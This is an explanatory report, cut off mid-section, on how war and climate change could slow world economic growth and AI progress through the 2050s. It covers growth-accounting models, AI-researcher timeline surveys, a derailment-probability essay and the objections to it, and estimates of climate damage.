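# Climate change and war as brakes on economic growth and AI up to the 2050s

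## What is forecast for the 2050s, and what counts as an outside shock?

Governments use forecasts of world output several decades ahead to plan pensions and infrastructure, and climate scientists use them to estimate future emissions. Most of these forecasts assume that present trends will continue, with populations aging, poorer countries catching up with richer ones, and technology improving at a steady pace. Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) instead expect that by the 2050s machines will do most of the work and output will grow far faster than it does today. Climate change and war could slow growth in either case. They could also lower output without holding back AI, or the reverse, because AI depends on a few particular goods, such as advanced chips and electric power, that make up a small part of what the world produces.

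Forecasters know that the trend could break. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, Halstead expects income per person to rise by several hundred percent by 2100 despite warming, but adds that a pandemic or a nuclear war might leave future people no richer than people today. The consultancy Capital Economics bases its forecast for 2050 on a world economy that splits into an American and a Chinese bloc, and warns that direct conflict between the blocs would cost substantially more than the forecast assumes. Both forecasts mention these catastrophes as caveats but leave them out of the projected figures.

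### Labour, capital and the rest

Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed 22 projections of the global economy and found that 13 of them rest on the neoclassical growth model, which goes back to the 1950s. Its core is a production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is the stock of capital (buildings, machines, roads), L is labour, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), meaning the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. For small yearly changes the equation turns into a sum, which economists call growth accounting:

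growth of output = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital + (1−α) × growth of labour

If α is 0.33 and TFP grows by 0.67% a year, capital by 1.5% and labour by 0.5%, then output grows by 0.67 + (0.33 × 1.5) + (0.67 × 0.5), or 1.5% a year. Forecasting output in 2055 means forecasting the growth of all three and adding up their weighted contributions.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, takes the population figures in its scenarios from the United Nations and projects employment from the past behaviour of each generation (Guillemette 2025, *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*). Investment adjusts slowly until capital equals 3.4 years of output. For productivity the OECD uses the efficiency of labour, a close relative of TFP, and assumes that it grows by 1% a year everywhere, and faster in countries that lag behind the United States. A country with average institutions closes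 about 1.3% of the gap each year. The 1% is roughly the average of the large advanced economies over the past 30 years and isn't based on a theory of invention. Before 2019 the OECD used 1.5%.

In this forecast, growth in world output slows from about 2.9% a year now to 2.1% in the early 2040s and around 1.3% in the second half of the century. Output doubles in 24 years at 2.9% growth, but takes 54 years at 1.3%. Most of the slowdown comes from demography. Growth in the working-age population adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to output growth today, but that contribution shrinks and turns negative in the early 2080s.

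Such forecasts are uncertain even without any named catastrophe. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* gives a median long-run projection of 1.5% a year for US growth, with a 68% range from 0.7% to 2.3%. If two economies of equal size grew at the two ends of that range for 25 years, the faster one would end up almost 50% larger.

Liu and McKibbin think major shocks such as war and upheaval are likely over the projection period, but find their nature so uncertain that including them is hard to justify. The OECD's *Annex A. Additional methodological information* similarly states that readers should assume anything the scenarios omit will stay as it is now. This is a reasonable way to build a baseline for comparing two pension policies, but it is misleading when someone reads the baseline as a prediction. If a war had a 20% chance of occurring and would lower output by 15%,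 the average over both possibilities would be 3% below the peaceful path. Few forecasters compute that average. The economists Ho and Mauro made the same complaint in 2014 about forecasts for countries at risk of civil war.

### The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Climate researchers use a standard set of futures called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) describes five of them in short narratives, chosen so that cutting emissions and adapting to warming are easy in some and hard in others. The pathways leave out climate change so that other researchers can add a given amount of warming and study the damage without counting it twice.

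| Pathway | Growth | Peace and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Somewhat slower in the long run, with more weight on well-being | Cooperation gradually improves |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Uneven, in line with the past century | Most economies politically stable |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Slow, with less investment in education and technology | Nationalism, trade barriers, regional conflicts |
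| SSP4, inequality | Moderate in rich and middle-income countries, poor ones lag | Unrest and conflict increasingly common |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Rapid | Closely integrated world markets |

Users tend to treat SSP2 as the central case, although O'Neill and colleagues did not mean it to be the most likely pathway. Technology advances in it "without fundamental breakthroughs". The SSP3 narrative includes conflict and mentions the eve of the First World War as a precedent, but the projections of gross domestic product (GDP) leave that conflict out. Three teams of modellers produced these projections, and Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, found no negative shocks in any of the three growth models. All three are versions of the neoclassical model in which poor countries catch up as their people become better educated. In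 the OECD team's figures for SSP3, the twelve poorest countries grow by an average of 3.2% a year until 2100, whereas they grew by 0.1% a year between 1970 and 2013.

*The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways* (Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues, 2023) simulates armed conflict and growth together along each pathway. Petrova and Hegre (2024) report that including conflict lowers expected national income at the end of the century by 25% on average across countries, and by 50 to 70% in countries such as Afghanistan, Niger and Yemen. The loss to the world economy is probably much smaller than that average, since the worst-hit countries produce little of the world's output. Buhaug and Vestby grant that the standard model works well for the economies that account for most of global GDP. However, their evidence on conflict begins in 1950, so it doesn't cover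 a world war, the case in which omitting conflict would matter most for the world total.

The 2025 update of the SSP figures allows for the pandemic and recent geopolitical events, but not for future shocks. Dellink (2024), who led the work on GDP, started from forecasts to 2028 that already included the effects of these events. For four countries in turmoil (Afghanistan, Palestine, Syria and Venezuela), IIASA's *Basic Drivers* (2025) warns that the projections "abstract from any further exogenous shocks" after 2020.

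### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Baselines leave out good surprises as well as bad ones. The largest candidate is transformative AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. Labour grows slowly because people take two decades to raise and educate. If software and robots could stand in for people, the labour term in the production function would grow as fast as factories could make computers. AI could also do the research that raises TFP. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work in which automating both production and research creates a feedback loop, where more output makes possible more machines and more ideas, which raise output again. The result is called explosive growth, in which the world economy grows many times faster than it does today. The rate is often put at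 30% a year or more, which would double output in under three years.

Most economists do not expect this. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff and others for unconditional forecasts, which take everything into account, including possible shocks. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% annual growth for the United States, compared with long-run baselines of about 1.7%. Published projections for the 2050s therefore range from little more than 1% growth to 30%, and a brake that matters greatly in one may hardly matter in another.

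### Outside the model, inside the world

An exogenous shock is an event that a model or forecast treats as caused by something outside what it models. An endogenous event is one that the model itself produces. Calling an event exogenous therefore describes where the modeller drew the boundary, and not necessarily how the world works. The neoclassical model, for example, treats technical progress as exogenous, although inventions depend on inventors, universities and money.

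Climate change shows how modellers can move the boundary. In the OECD's earlier scenarios, warming had no effect on output. For the 2025 edition, Guillemette added a simple carbon cycle and a damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into a share of output lost. In the model, output now causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming lowers output, by about 4% in 2050 in the median case. Climate economists have long linked the economy, emissions, warming and damage in integrated assessment models, but Liu and McKibbin point out that even these models usually use underlying growth figures from other sources, often the SSPs.

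War is harder to model as part of the forecast instead of as an outside shock, but Petrova and colleagues did so for armed conflict. In their simulation, fighting slows growth, and slow growth makes fighting more likely. The same may hold for wars between major powers. O'Neill and colleagues imagine economic trouble in large economies feeding nationalism and protectionism. A contest over AI could also conceivably raise or lower the odds of war.

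A forecaster who first estimates when transformative AI will arrive, and then makes a single adjustment for war, assumes that the chance of war doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. If fast progress makes war more likely, that adjustment is too small in the scenarios where AI seemed closest.

### Level effects and growth effects

A shock can reduce output through a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect lowers output once and leaves its later growth rate unchanged. If a disaster removes 10% of output and growth then resumes at its old pace, the economy will still be 10% smaller in 2055 than it would have been. A growth effect lowers the growth rate itself, so the gap widens every year. If an economy grows by 2.0% a year instead of 2.5%, after 10 years it is about 5% smaller than it would have been. The shortfall is 1 − (1.020/1.025)^30, or about 14%, after 30 years and 22% after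 50. It exceeds the 10% loss from the disaster after 21 or 22 years.

A temporary slowdown in growth can leave a lasting level effect. If growth slows for a decade and then returns to its old rate, output stays below the path it would otherwise have followed. Much of the dispute over the cost of warming is about whether heat slows growth temporarily or permanently, and Guillemette sides with those who think the slowdown is temporary.

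The effect of a shock also depends on which input it hits. With α at 0.33, destroying a tenth of all capital lowers output by only about 3.4%. Neoclassical theory predicts that this loss fades through unusually fast growth, because the first factories and bridges that people rebuild add the most to output. A 10% fall in the efficiency of labour lowers output by about 7% at once and by 10% in the long run, since a less productive economy also supports less capital. The bombing of cities may therefore reduce long-run output less than the ruins suggest, provided that the people, skills and institutions survive.

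### From lost output to lost years

A percentage of GDP says little about timing, and for the 2050s timing is often what people want to know. A level loss converts into a delay as follows. Let output be 1 when the shock comes, let the shock remove a share D, and let growth continue at the rate g. After T years output is (1 − D) × (1 + g)^T. It is back to 1 when

(1 − D) × (1 + g)^T = 1

and solving for T gives

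T = ln(1/(1 − D)) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From then on the economy reaches every milestone T years later than it would have done. With a loss of 10% and growth of 2.5%, T is 0.1054/0.0247, about 4.3 years.

| Share of output lost | Delay at 2.5% growth | Delay at 1.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 years | 4.0 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years | 8.2 years |
| 20% | 9.0 years | 17.3 years |
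| 30% | 14.4 years | 27.6 years |

A given loss of output sets an economy back longer when growth is slower. At 30% annual growth, a 10% loss would set it back about five months. An economy that grows by 2.0% a year instead of 2.5% for 30 years ends up about 6 years behind if growth then returns to 2.5%. If growth stays at 2.0%, the delay keeps lengthening.

The formula assumes that g is the same before and after the shock, so it overstates the delay where rebuilding is quick and understates it where growth also slows. It also measures the delay in reaching a given level of output, and the delay to AI may be different. A war that cost the world 2% of GDP but destroyed the factories for advanced chips could delay AI, which needs enormous computing power (compute, for short), by much more than the ten months the formula gives. A drought that cost the same 2% of GDP in lost farm output might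 not delay AI at all.

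## Do AI forecasts allow for war and climate change?

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ in how they treat the chance of a war. Some leave it out, some weigh it along with everything else, and some estimate its effect separately, so their dates are not directly comparable.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In the survey a year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. Respondents in both surveys were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

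The clause excludes futures in which a world war, a lethal pandemic or an economic collapse holds back research, but its effect on milder trouble is less clear. A blockade that cut off advanced chips would leave laboratories open, so respondents might disagree about whether it counts as a major disruption of science. Gradual damage from warming probably doesn't count, so respondents could allow for it. Because the clause excludes major setbacks but not good surprises, such as a government crash programme, the date leans early.

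To turn the 2047 date into an unconditional forecast, one needs the chance d that a disruption delays AI past 2047 in a world where it would otherwise have arrived by then:

chance by 2047 = 0.5 × (1 − d)

The chance falls from 50% to 45% if d is 10%, and to 35% if d is 30%. Grace and colleagues did not ask AI researchers to estimate d, and they warn that these researchers may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI.

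Others often quote the result without the condition, although the survey's abstract includes it. Karger and colleagues omit it when they cite the 2047 date, as does *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, in its list of key findings.

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when all occupations would become fully automatable, without including the clause. Their answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. The missing clause can hardly explain most of the 69-year gap between the 50% dates for the two questions, because respondents would have to expect disruptions that typically set AI back by decades. The occupations question also followed a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. Grace and colleagues mention both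 differences but do not know what accounts for the gap.

The same survey got very different forecasts depending on how it asked the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is almost twice the nine-year delay that a 20% loss of output causes in an economy growing by 2.5% a year. The survey assigned these two formats at random but didn't randomly include or omit the clause, so its data can't show by how many years the clause changes the forecasts.

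In July 2025 AlexChalk asked an online forum for more recent surveys of AI researchers (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Grace replied that results from a newer wave, from 2024, would be out soon. The April 2026 review still cites the 2023 dates.

A different panel of experts, known as LEAP, gave more recent forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The institute mentions no instruction to ignore disruptions. However,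 its definition of AGI sets a lower bar than the 2023 survey, because it covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labour.

The LEAP experts answered after the war with Iran had begun, yet they expected AI to have a slightly larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. Their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. If the war lowered their forecasts, other news, presumably about AI itself, raised them by more.

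### Forecasts that take everything into account

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. Participants forecast average US growth from 2045 to 2049, first with everything taken into account and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance.

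| Group | Growth, everything considered | Growth under rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |

The figures in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile. Economists put a one in ten chance on growth of 0.4% or less, so their forecasts allow for bad futures, but the range doesn't show what would cause them.

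In their written explanations, respondents most often said they expected modest growth because new technologies spread slowly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an aging population, declining immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. But each respondent gave a single growth figure that combined all these influences, so nobody can tell how much they lowered it for climate or conflict.

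An unconditional median can also hide a disaster that the forecaster takes seriously. Suppose they see a 20% chance of a war that would push growth below anything likely in peacetime. The war outcomes are the worst 20%, so the other 30% below the median are peaceful. Since peaceful outcomes make up 80% of the total, the overall median is at the 37.5th percentile (30/80) of the peaceful range. The risk of war lowers the median somewhat, but by the same amount whether the war would cut output by a tenth or by half, whereas an average would fall further for the more destructive war.

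Using a growth rate as the measure hides even more. If a war in 2035 lowered output but not its later growth rate, growth from 2045 to 2049 would be the same as without the war. A respondent who was certain of such a war could therefore give the same answer as one who expected peace.

The LEAP economists, who answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gave a higher median for the late 2040s than the main sample did, 3.0% against 2.5%. Both surveys closed around the time the war with Iran began, so the answers reflect little or nothing of what forecasters learned from it.

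### Estimating the chance of derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, included a separate probability for war in their forecast. They wrote the essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy on how likely transformative AI was by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, estimating each on the assumption that the others were on course.

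Five of the ten concern technology and industry. Their estimated chances are 60% for finding suitable algorithms, 40% for finding a way for AI to learn faster than people, 16% for running costs below $25 an hour, 60% for cheap and capable robots, and 46% for a sufficient expansion of chips and power. Multiplied together, they give about 1.1%. The other five concern derailment, meaning an event that would delay transformative AI past the date in question.

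| Cause of delay | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| Regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| All five together | 38% | 72% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their figure for war on two estimates: a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past that year. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of derailment by war, and so a 70% chance of avoiding it.

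Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied on other people's forecasts for the 40%. Six superforecasters had given a median chance of 14% for a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the annual risk stays constant, the chance over fifteen years is 1 − 0.86³, or 36%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave 45% for a war between great powers by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards lower figures, 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, but then moved up to 40% because they expect progress towards AGI to make war more likely. This increase is smaller than their text suggests, because independent risks of 30% and 10% already combine to 37%. The adjustment approaches ten points only if the two wars largely overlap.

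The 75% reflects the many ways a war could hold back AI. It could destroy chip factories or cut off their supplies, frighten investors, pull engineers into the army, or divert computing power to military use. Many leading researchers also live in and around San Francisco and London. The remaining 25% covers wars that stay limited or come too late to matter.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of derailing AI, which leaves about a 90% chance that neither does. They assume that a depression happens once in 200 years, or a 10% chance in 20 years, and that half of depressions would delay AI enough to derail it. US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s.

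Regulation and delay caused by AI differ from the other three because they are responses to AI rather than shocks from outside. Governments might act to protect jobs or national security, and an AI that was very capable but still expensive might itself advise people to slow down. Multiplying all five gives

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.377

so the essay implies a 62% chance that something derails AI that was otherwise on course. Combined with the 1.1%, this produces the headline figure of 0.4%. War, pandemic and depression alone leave 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%. If that also held for the 2047 date in the survey of AI researchers, the 50% chance would drop to about 30%.

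The essay has no separate factor for climate change. Warming does its damage gradually, so it fits awkwardly into a list of events that either happen or do not. It could still affect other factors, for instance by making power plants harder to run or wars more likely. Adding a factor of 98% would lower the result only from 37.7% to 36.9%, while one of 80% would lower it to 30%. Choosing a figure requires an estimate of how far warming would slow the building of chips and power plants, which the essay does not include.

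The two columns of the table roughly bracket the risk for the 2050s. The chance that war, pandemic or depression derails AI is 40% for the 2043 deadline and 16% for 2100, because a later deadline leaves more time to recover. If AI would have arrived in 2038 and a war delays it by eight years, it arrives in 2046, too late for 2043 but well before 2055. For someone who expects AI only in 2052, the same delay would push it to 2060, past a 2055 deadline.

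### Objections to the estimate

Readers raised several objections to the essay when it appeared on a discussion forum. One was that the war estimate does not fit the steps before it. Most of the risk comes from Taiwan, where factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. But the essay's fifth step assumes that the world has expanded chip production massively, in which case Taiwan would probably make a smaller share. The essay's side accepted this in reply and said the estimate might depend too much on where factories are today. The objection is a good one, but its strength depends on whether war comes before the new factories open. They take years to build, and until then a war would hit production while it is still concentrated in Taiwan. A similar objection applies to regulation. Strict rules would also slow algorithms and hardware, so if those have advanced on schedule, strict rules are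 less likely to be in place.

Another dispute concerned timing. If the five technical steps have only a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare worlds where they do happen, they probably happen just before the deadline, which leaves hardly any time for a war to interfere afterwards. The reply was that derailments come before the technical steps are complete. On this reading, the first five numbers give the chance that AI would arrive if nothing derailed it, and the other five give the chance that nothing does. This is coherent and has the same structure as the formula with d above. But parts of the essay raise the odds of war and engineered pandemics by assuming that AGI already exists, and those arguments apply only to the last stretch before transformative AI, not to the whole 20 years. The essay's defenders answered that they expect AGI, in an expensive or uneven form, to arrive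 well before transformative AI.

The most damaging objection was that the essay counts shocks only when they slow AI down. The critic proposed adding "rerailments", extreme events that push AI over the threshold when it would otherwise have missed the date. An international race could do this, as could a scientific breakthrough by an expensive superintelligence or an investment boom. With a 5% chance for each of the three, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The total becomes

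0.99 × 0.14 + 0.01 × 0.38 = 14%

which is over 30 times the original estimate. Even at 1% each, the total would be about 3%. The reply accepted that the essay had left such scenarios out and called it very reasonable to include them.

The size of this correction depends on how likely AI was to arrive anyway. In the essay's numbers, AI is off course in 99% of futures, so almost any chance of a rescue swamps the rest. The critic granted that a world that misses the date by decades is much harder to rescue than a world that barely makes it is to derail. For someone who thinks AI has an even chance of arriving on time without shocks, the balance is different. With the essay's 60% for avoiding war, pandemic and depression, and the critic's 14% for a rescue, the chance is

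0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 37%

compared with 50% if nothing extreme happens. On these numbers shocks lower the chance of AI on time whenever the undisturbed chance is above about 26%, and raise it when it is below. People who think AI is close should therefore regard war mainly as a brake, while those who think it is far off have more reason to regard an arms race as an accelerator.

### What AI progress has overtaken

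The technical half of the essay has aged badly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of the computing power AGI would need on the human brain, which they estimated performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. They were very unsure of this figure and allowed that it could be 10,000 times too high or too low. A critic pointed out in 2023 that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with far less computing power than such figures imply.

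There is now a stronger example from mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only about a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. If each agent had needed the essay's central estimate of 10²⁰ operations per second, together they would have required the equivalent of a billion Nvidia H100s, far more than anyone has made. The H100, a leading AI chip when the essay came out, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. AI therefore needs much less computing power than the essay's central estimate, at least for research of this kind.

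This also weakens the 60% for algorithms and the 16% for running costs, at least for work people do at a computer. It affects the 60% for robots and the 46% for expanding chips and power less, because robots, chips and power depend on factories and construction. These physical steps are also the ones a war could most easily interrupt.

If AI is closer than the essay assumed, a shock has less time to derail it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise readers who expect transformative AI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially, but don't say by how much. A 40% chance of severe war over 20 years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 2.5% a year, or 23% over ten years and 12% over five. With the same 75% chance of delay, the risk that war derails AI falls from 30% over 20 years to about 17% over ten and 9% over five.

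### War in current timeline models

Many current AI forecasts extrapolate trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, rather than relying on surveys. These models, including those of the research group Epoch AI, mostly seem to leave out geopolitical events such as a crisis over Taiwan. A modeller who extends past growth in computing power assumes that factories will keep shipping chips at an increasing rate, which a blockade of Taiwan could stop within weeks.

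Forecasters who include war in their scenarios often make it a consequence of AI. The blog post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* observes that most AI forecasts treat a conflict over Taiwan as largely about AI, and argues that there is a decent chance of war before either side takes AGI seriously. China has other reasons to want the island, and its military build-up is already under way. If so, the risk of war doesn't depend on AI advancing, and the danger to AI is greatest while chip production remains concentrated in Taiwan. Like the 2047 date, a date from a timeline model that leaves out this risk assumes no such war, but the modeller may never have stated that assumption.

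## How much could climate change reduce output by the 2050s?

Published estimates of how much climate change could reduce world output around 2050 range from a little over 1% to 28%. With growth of 2.5% a year, the lowest estimate would set the world economy back by about seven months and the highest by about 13 years. Little of this spread comes from differences in projected temperature, because past emissions and existing power plants, cars and buildings largely determine how warm the world will be by 2050. On current policies, it will probably be about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. The estimates differ mainly because economists disagree about how heat affects an economy, especially whether the economy recovers from it.

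### Damage functions

The best-known damage function belongs to DICE, an integrated assessment model that goes back to about 1990 and that the US and other governments have used to put a price on carbon emissions. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the latest version, DICE-2023. It starts from the neoclassical production function and takes two slices off the result:

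Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^γ × L^(1−γ)

Q is the output that remains, and A, K and L are again TFP, capital and labour. Λ is the share of output that the world spends on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share it loses to warming. The damage function gives Ω from the rise in temperature since 1765, written T:

Ω = ψ₁ × T + ψ₂ × T²

In the standard version, ψ₁ is zero and ψ₂ is about 0.00347, so the loss at 2 °C is 0.00347 × 2², or 1.4% of output. The loss is 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. Under current policies, warming in the model reaches 3.6 °C in 2100, with a loss of 4.4%.

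In each period of the model, output produces emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. A slightly poorer world also invests slightly less, so its capital grows more slowly. But TFP grows at a preset rate regardless of temperature, so by construction warming mostly lowers the level of output rather than its long-run growth rate. If the temperature stopped rising, the share of output lost would stop rising too.

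Of the 3.1% loss at 3 °C, only 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of climate damage. Barrage and Nordhaus add 1 percentage point for tipping points (thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly) and, based on judgement, 0.5 for everything else the studies omit. They also ran the model with a damage function that other researchers proposed, which gives losses of 4% at 2 °C and 9% at 3 °C.

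Even within one model, the choice between a level effect and a growth effect can matter more than the choice of studies. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026), which adds AI to the DICE model, tests both effects using the same meta-analysis. The level effect, based on 69 estimates of total damage, lowers output by 2.1% at 3 °C of warming. The growth effect, based on studies of growth, lowers the yearly growth rate by about 0.6 percentage points at 3 °C, which would reduce output by 14% after 25 years at that temperature.

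### Regressions on past weather

Those growth studies instead estimate the effect of heat from historical data. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, used data on output per person and temperature in 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. They compared each country with itself, checking, for example, whether Nigeria grew more slowly in years that were hot for Nigeria. Comparing hot countries with cold ones would have mixed up the effects of heat with those of institutions, disease and colonial history. They also removed each country's own slow trends and anything that affected all countries in the same year, such as an oil crisis, so that the remaining variation was close to random weather.

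They then fitted a curve to it:

growth = β₁ × T + β₂ × T² + other terms

Here T is a country's average temperature in a given year. Because β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, growth peaks at a temperature of −β₁/(2β₂), about 13 °C. One extra degree changes growth by roughly 2β₂ × (T − 13). With β₂ at about −0.0005, a country that averages 25 °C loses 1.2 percentage points of growth in a year that is one degree hotter than usual, while a country that averages 5 °C gains 0.8 points. The United States averages 13.6 °C, so an extra degree barely changes its growth.

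The researchers took each country's expected temperature for every year, read the change in growth off the curve, and compounded it. A country at 25 °C that warms by one degree and stays there loses 1.2 percentage points of growth every year, so after 25 years its output is 26% lower than it would have been without the warming. Burke and colleagues project that unmitigated warming would leave average global incomes about 23% lower in 2100.

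This projection treats a permanent rise in temperature as a long run of hot years, although farmers and builders can prepare for a lasting change in climate in ways they can't for an unexpected hot year. It also assumes that the economy never makes up the growth it loses in a hot year. Most later disputes have been about this second assumption.

### Does output recover after a hot year?

Permanent warming has a level effect if growth rebounds after a hot year and brings output back to its old path, and a growth effect if growth merely returns to normal. Economists can try to tell the two apart by adding earlier years' temperatures to the regression and checking whether growth rebounds.

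The answer depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. In *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Environmental Protection Agency, describe the evidence for permanent effects in the 2015 study as suggestive but statistically ambiguous. In 2021, Newell, Prest and Sexton estimated 800 plausible versions of the regression and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Many did about equally well, but those with growth effects were consistent with anything from an 84% loss to a 359% gain by 2100, while those with level effects clustered around losses of 1 to 3%, close to the results of DICE.

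Harding and colleagues (2025) started from the catch-up growth that neoclassical theory predicts after a loss. A regression without a term for this convergence makes every loss permanent, whatever the data contain. Adding one changes the arithmetic as follows. Let heat take b off growth each year, and let the economy close a share λ of the gap between its actual output and its normal path:

yearly change in the gap = b − λ × gap

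The gap stops widening when it reaches b/λ. With illustrative values of 0.3% for b and 5% for λ, that is 6%.

| Loss of output | After 25 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 7% | 20% |
| Economy closes 5% of the gap each year | 4% | 6% |

Harding and colleagues found significant short-run effects of heat on growth but no significant sign of permanent ones. Their correction lowers the projected loss in 2100 to single digits. The table also shows that the dispute matters much less for the 2050s than for 2100.

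Nath, Ramey and Klenow (2025), in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?*, argue that countries' incomes can't keep diverging forever, because technology spreads across borders. A hot country keeps gaining from inventions made elsewhere even if heat holds its own economy back. They also account for the tendency of a hot year to be followed by more warm years. In a country that averages 15 °C, about 9% of a temperature shock remains nine years later, so part of the apparent lasting effect of one hot year comes from the warm years that follow. They conclude that the damage to growth is persistent but not permanent. They project that unabated warming would reduce world GDP by 8 to 13%, which is at least three to six times as much as level-effect estimates and 25 to 70% less than estimates with permanent growth effects.

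The argument from technology does not address the possibility that warming slows invention in the leading countries, which would slow growth everywhere. Casey and colleagues (2023) tested for this effect in total factor productivity (TFP) and found that heat persistently lowers the level of TFP but not its growth rate. This makes a permanent growth effect less likely, although the test covers only the modest warming of the past.

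Some of the disagreement between published estimates comes from different projections of population, income, emissions and warming, rather than from econometrics. Kopits and colleagues reran the main regressions with the same projections. Among the studies that find some persistence, the loss to the United States in 2100 was 0.4 to 3.4% of GDP, a lower and narrower range than in the original papers. The United States is close to the temperature at which economies do best, so the loss for the world would be higher.

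### Global instead of local temperature

The regressions above use each country's own temperature and discard whatever affects all countries in the same year. This excludes oil crises, but also the effects of unusual heat across the whole planet. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, therefore used natural swings in global temperature, which are much more closely associated with storms, droughts and other extremes than a single country's average temperature is. In the January 2026 revision, they estimate that 1 °C of warming reduces world GDP by more than 20% in the long run. According to a summary of the paper, their growth model projects that if warming reaches 3 °C by 2100, output will be 28% lower in 2050 and 53% lower in 2100 than it would be without further warming.

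They make a sound case for using global temperature, since a local hot spell is a poor stand-in for climate change. Their statistical evidence is weaker, because global temperature provides only one observation a year, compared with thousands in total from a panel of countries, and a few of the warm years may have coincided with recessions that had other causes. Kopits and colleagues left the study out of their comparison because time-series methods make such influences harder to control for. Natural swings in global temperature are also only a few tenths of a degree, so the figure for a full degree is an extrapolation. The result is a reason to take a very large loss seriously, but it is too fragile to serve as a central estimate.

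### The retraction of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

The most widely quoted figure for mid-century came from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published in *Nature* in April 2024. They concluded that past emissions had already committed the world to an income loss of 19% within 26 years, with a likely range of 11 to 29%, or $38 trillion a year by 2049. They used data on regions within countries, added rainfall and temperature variability to the usual measure, average temperature, and allowed the effects of a shock to build up for up to ten years.

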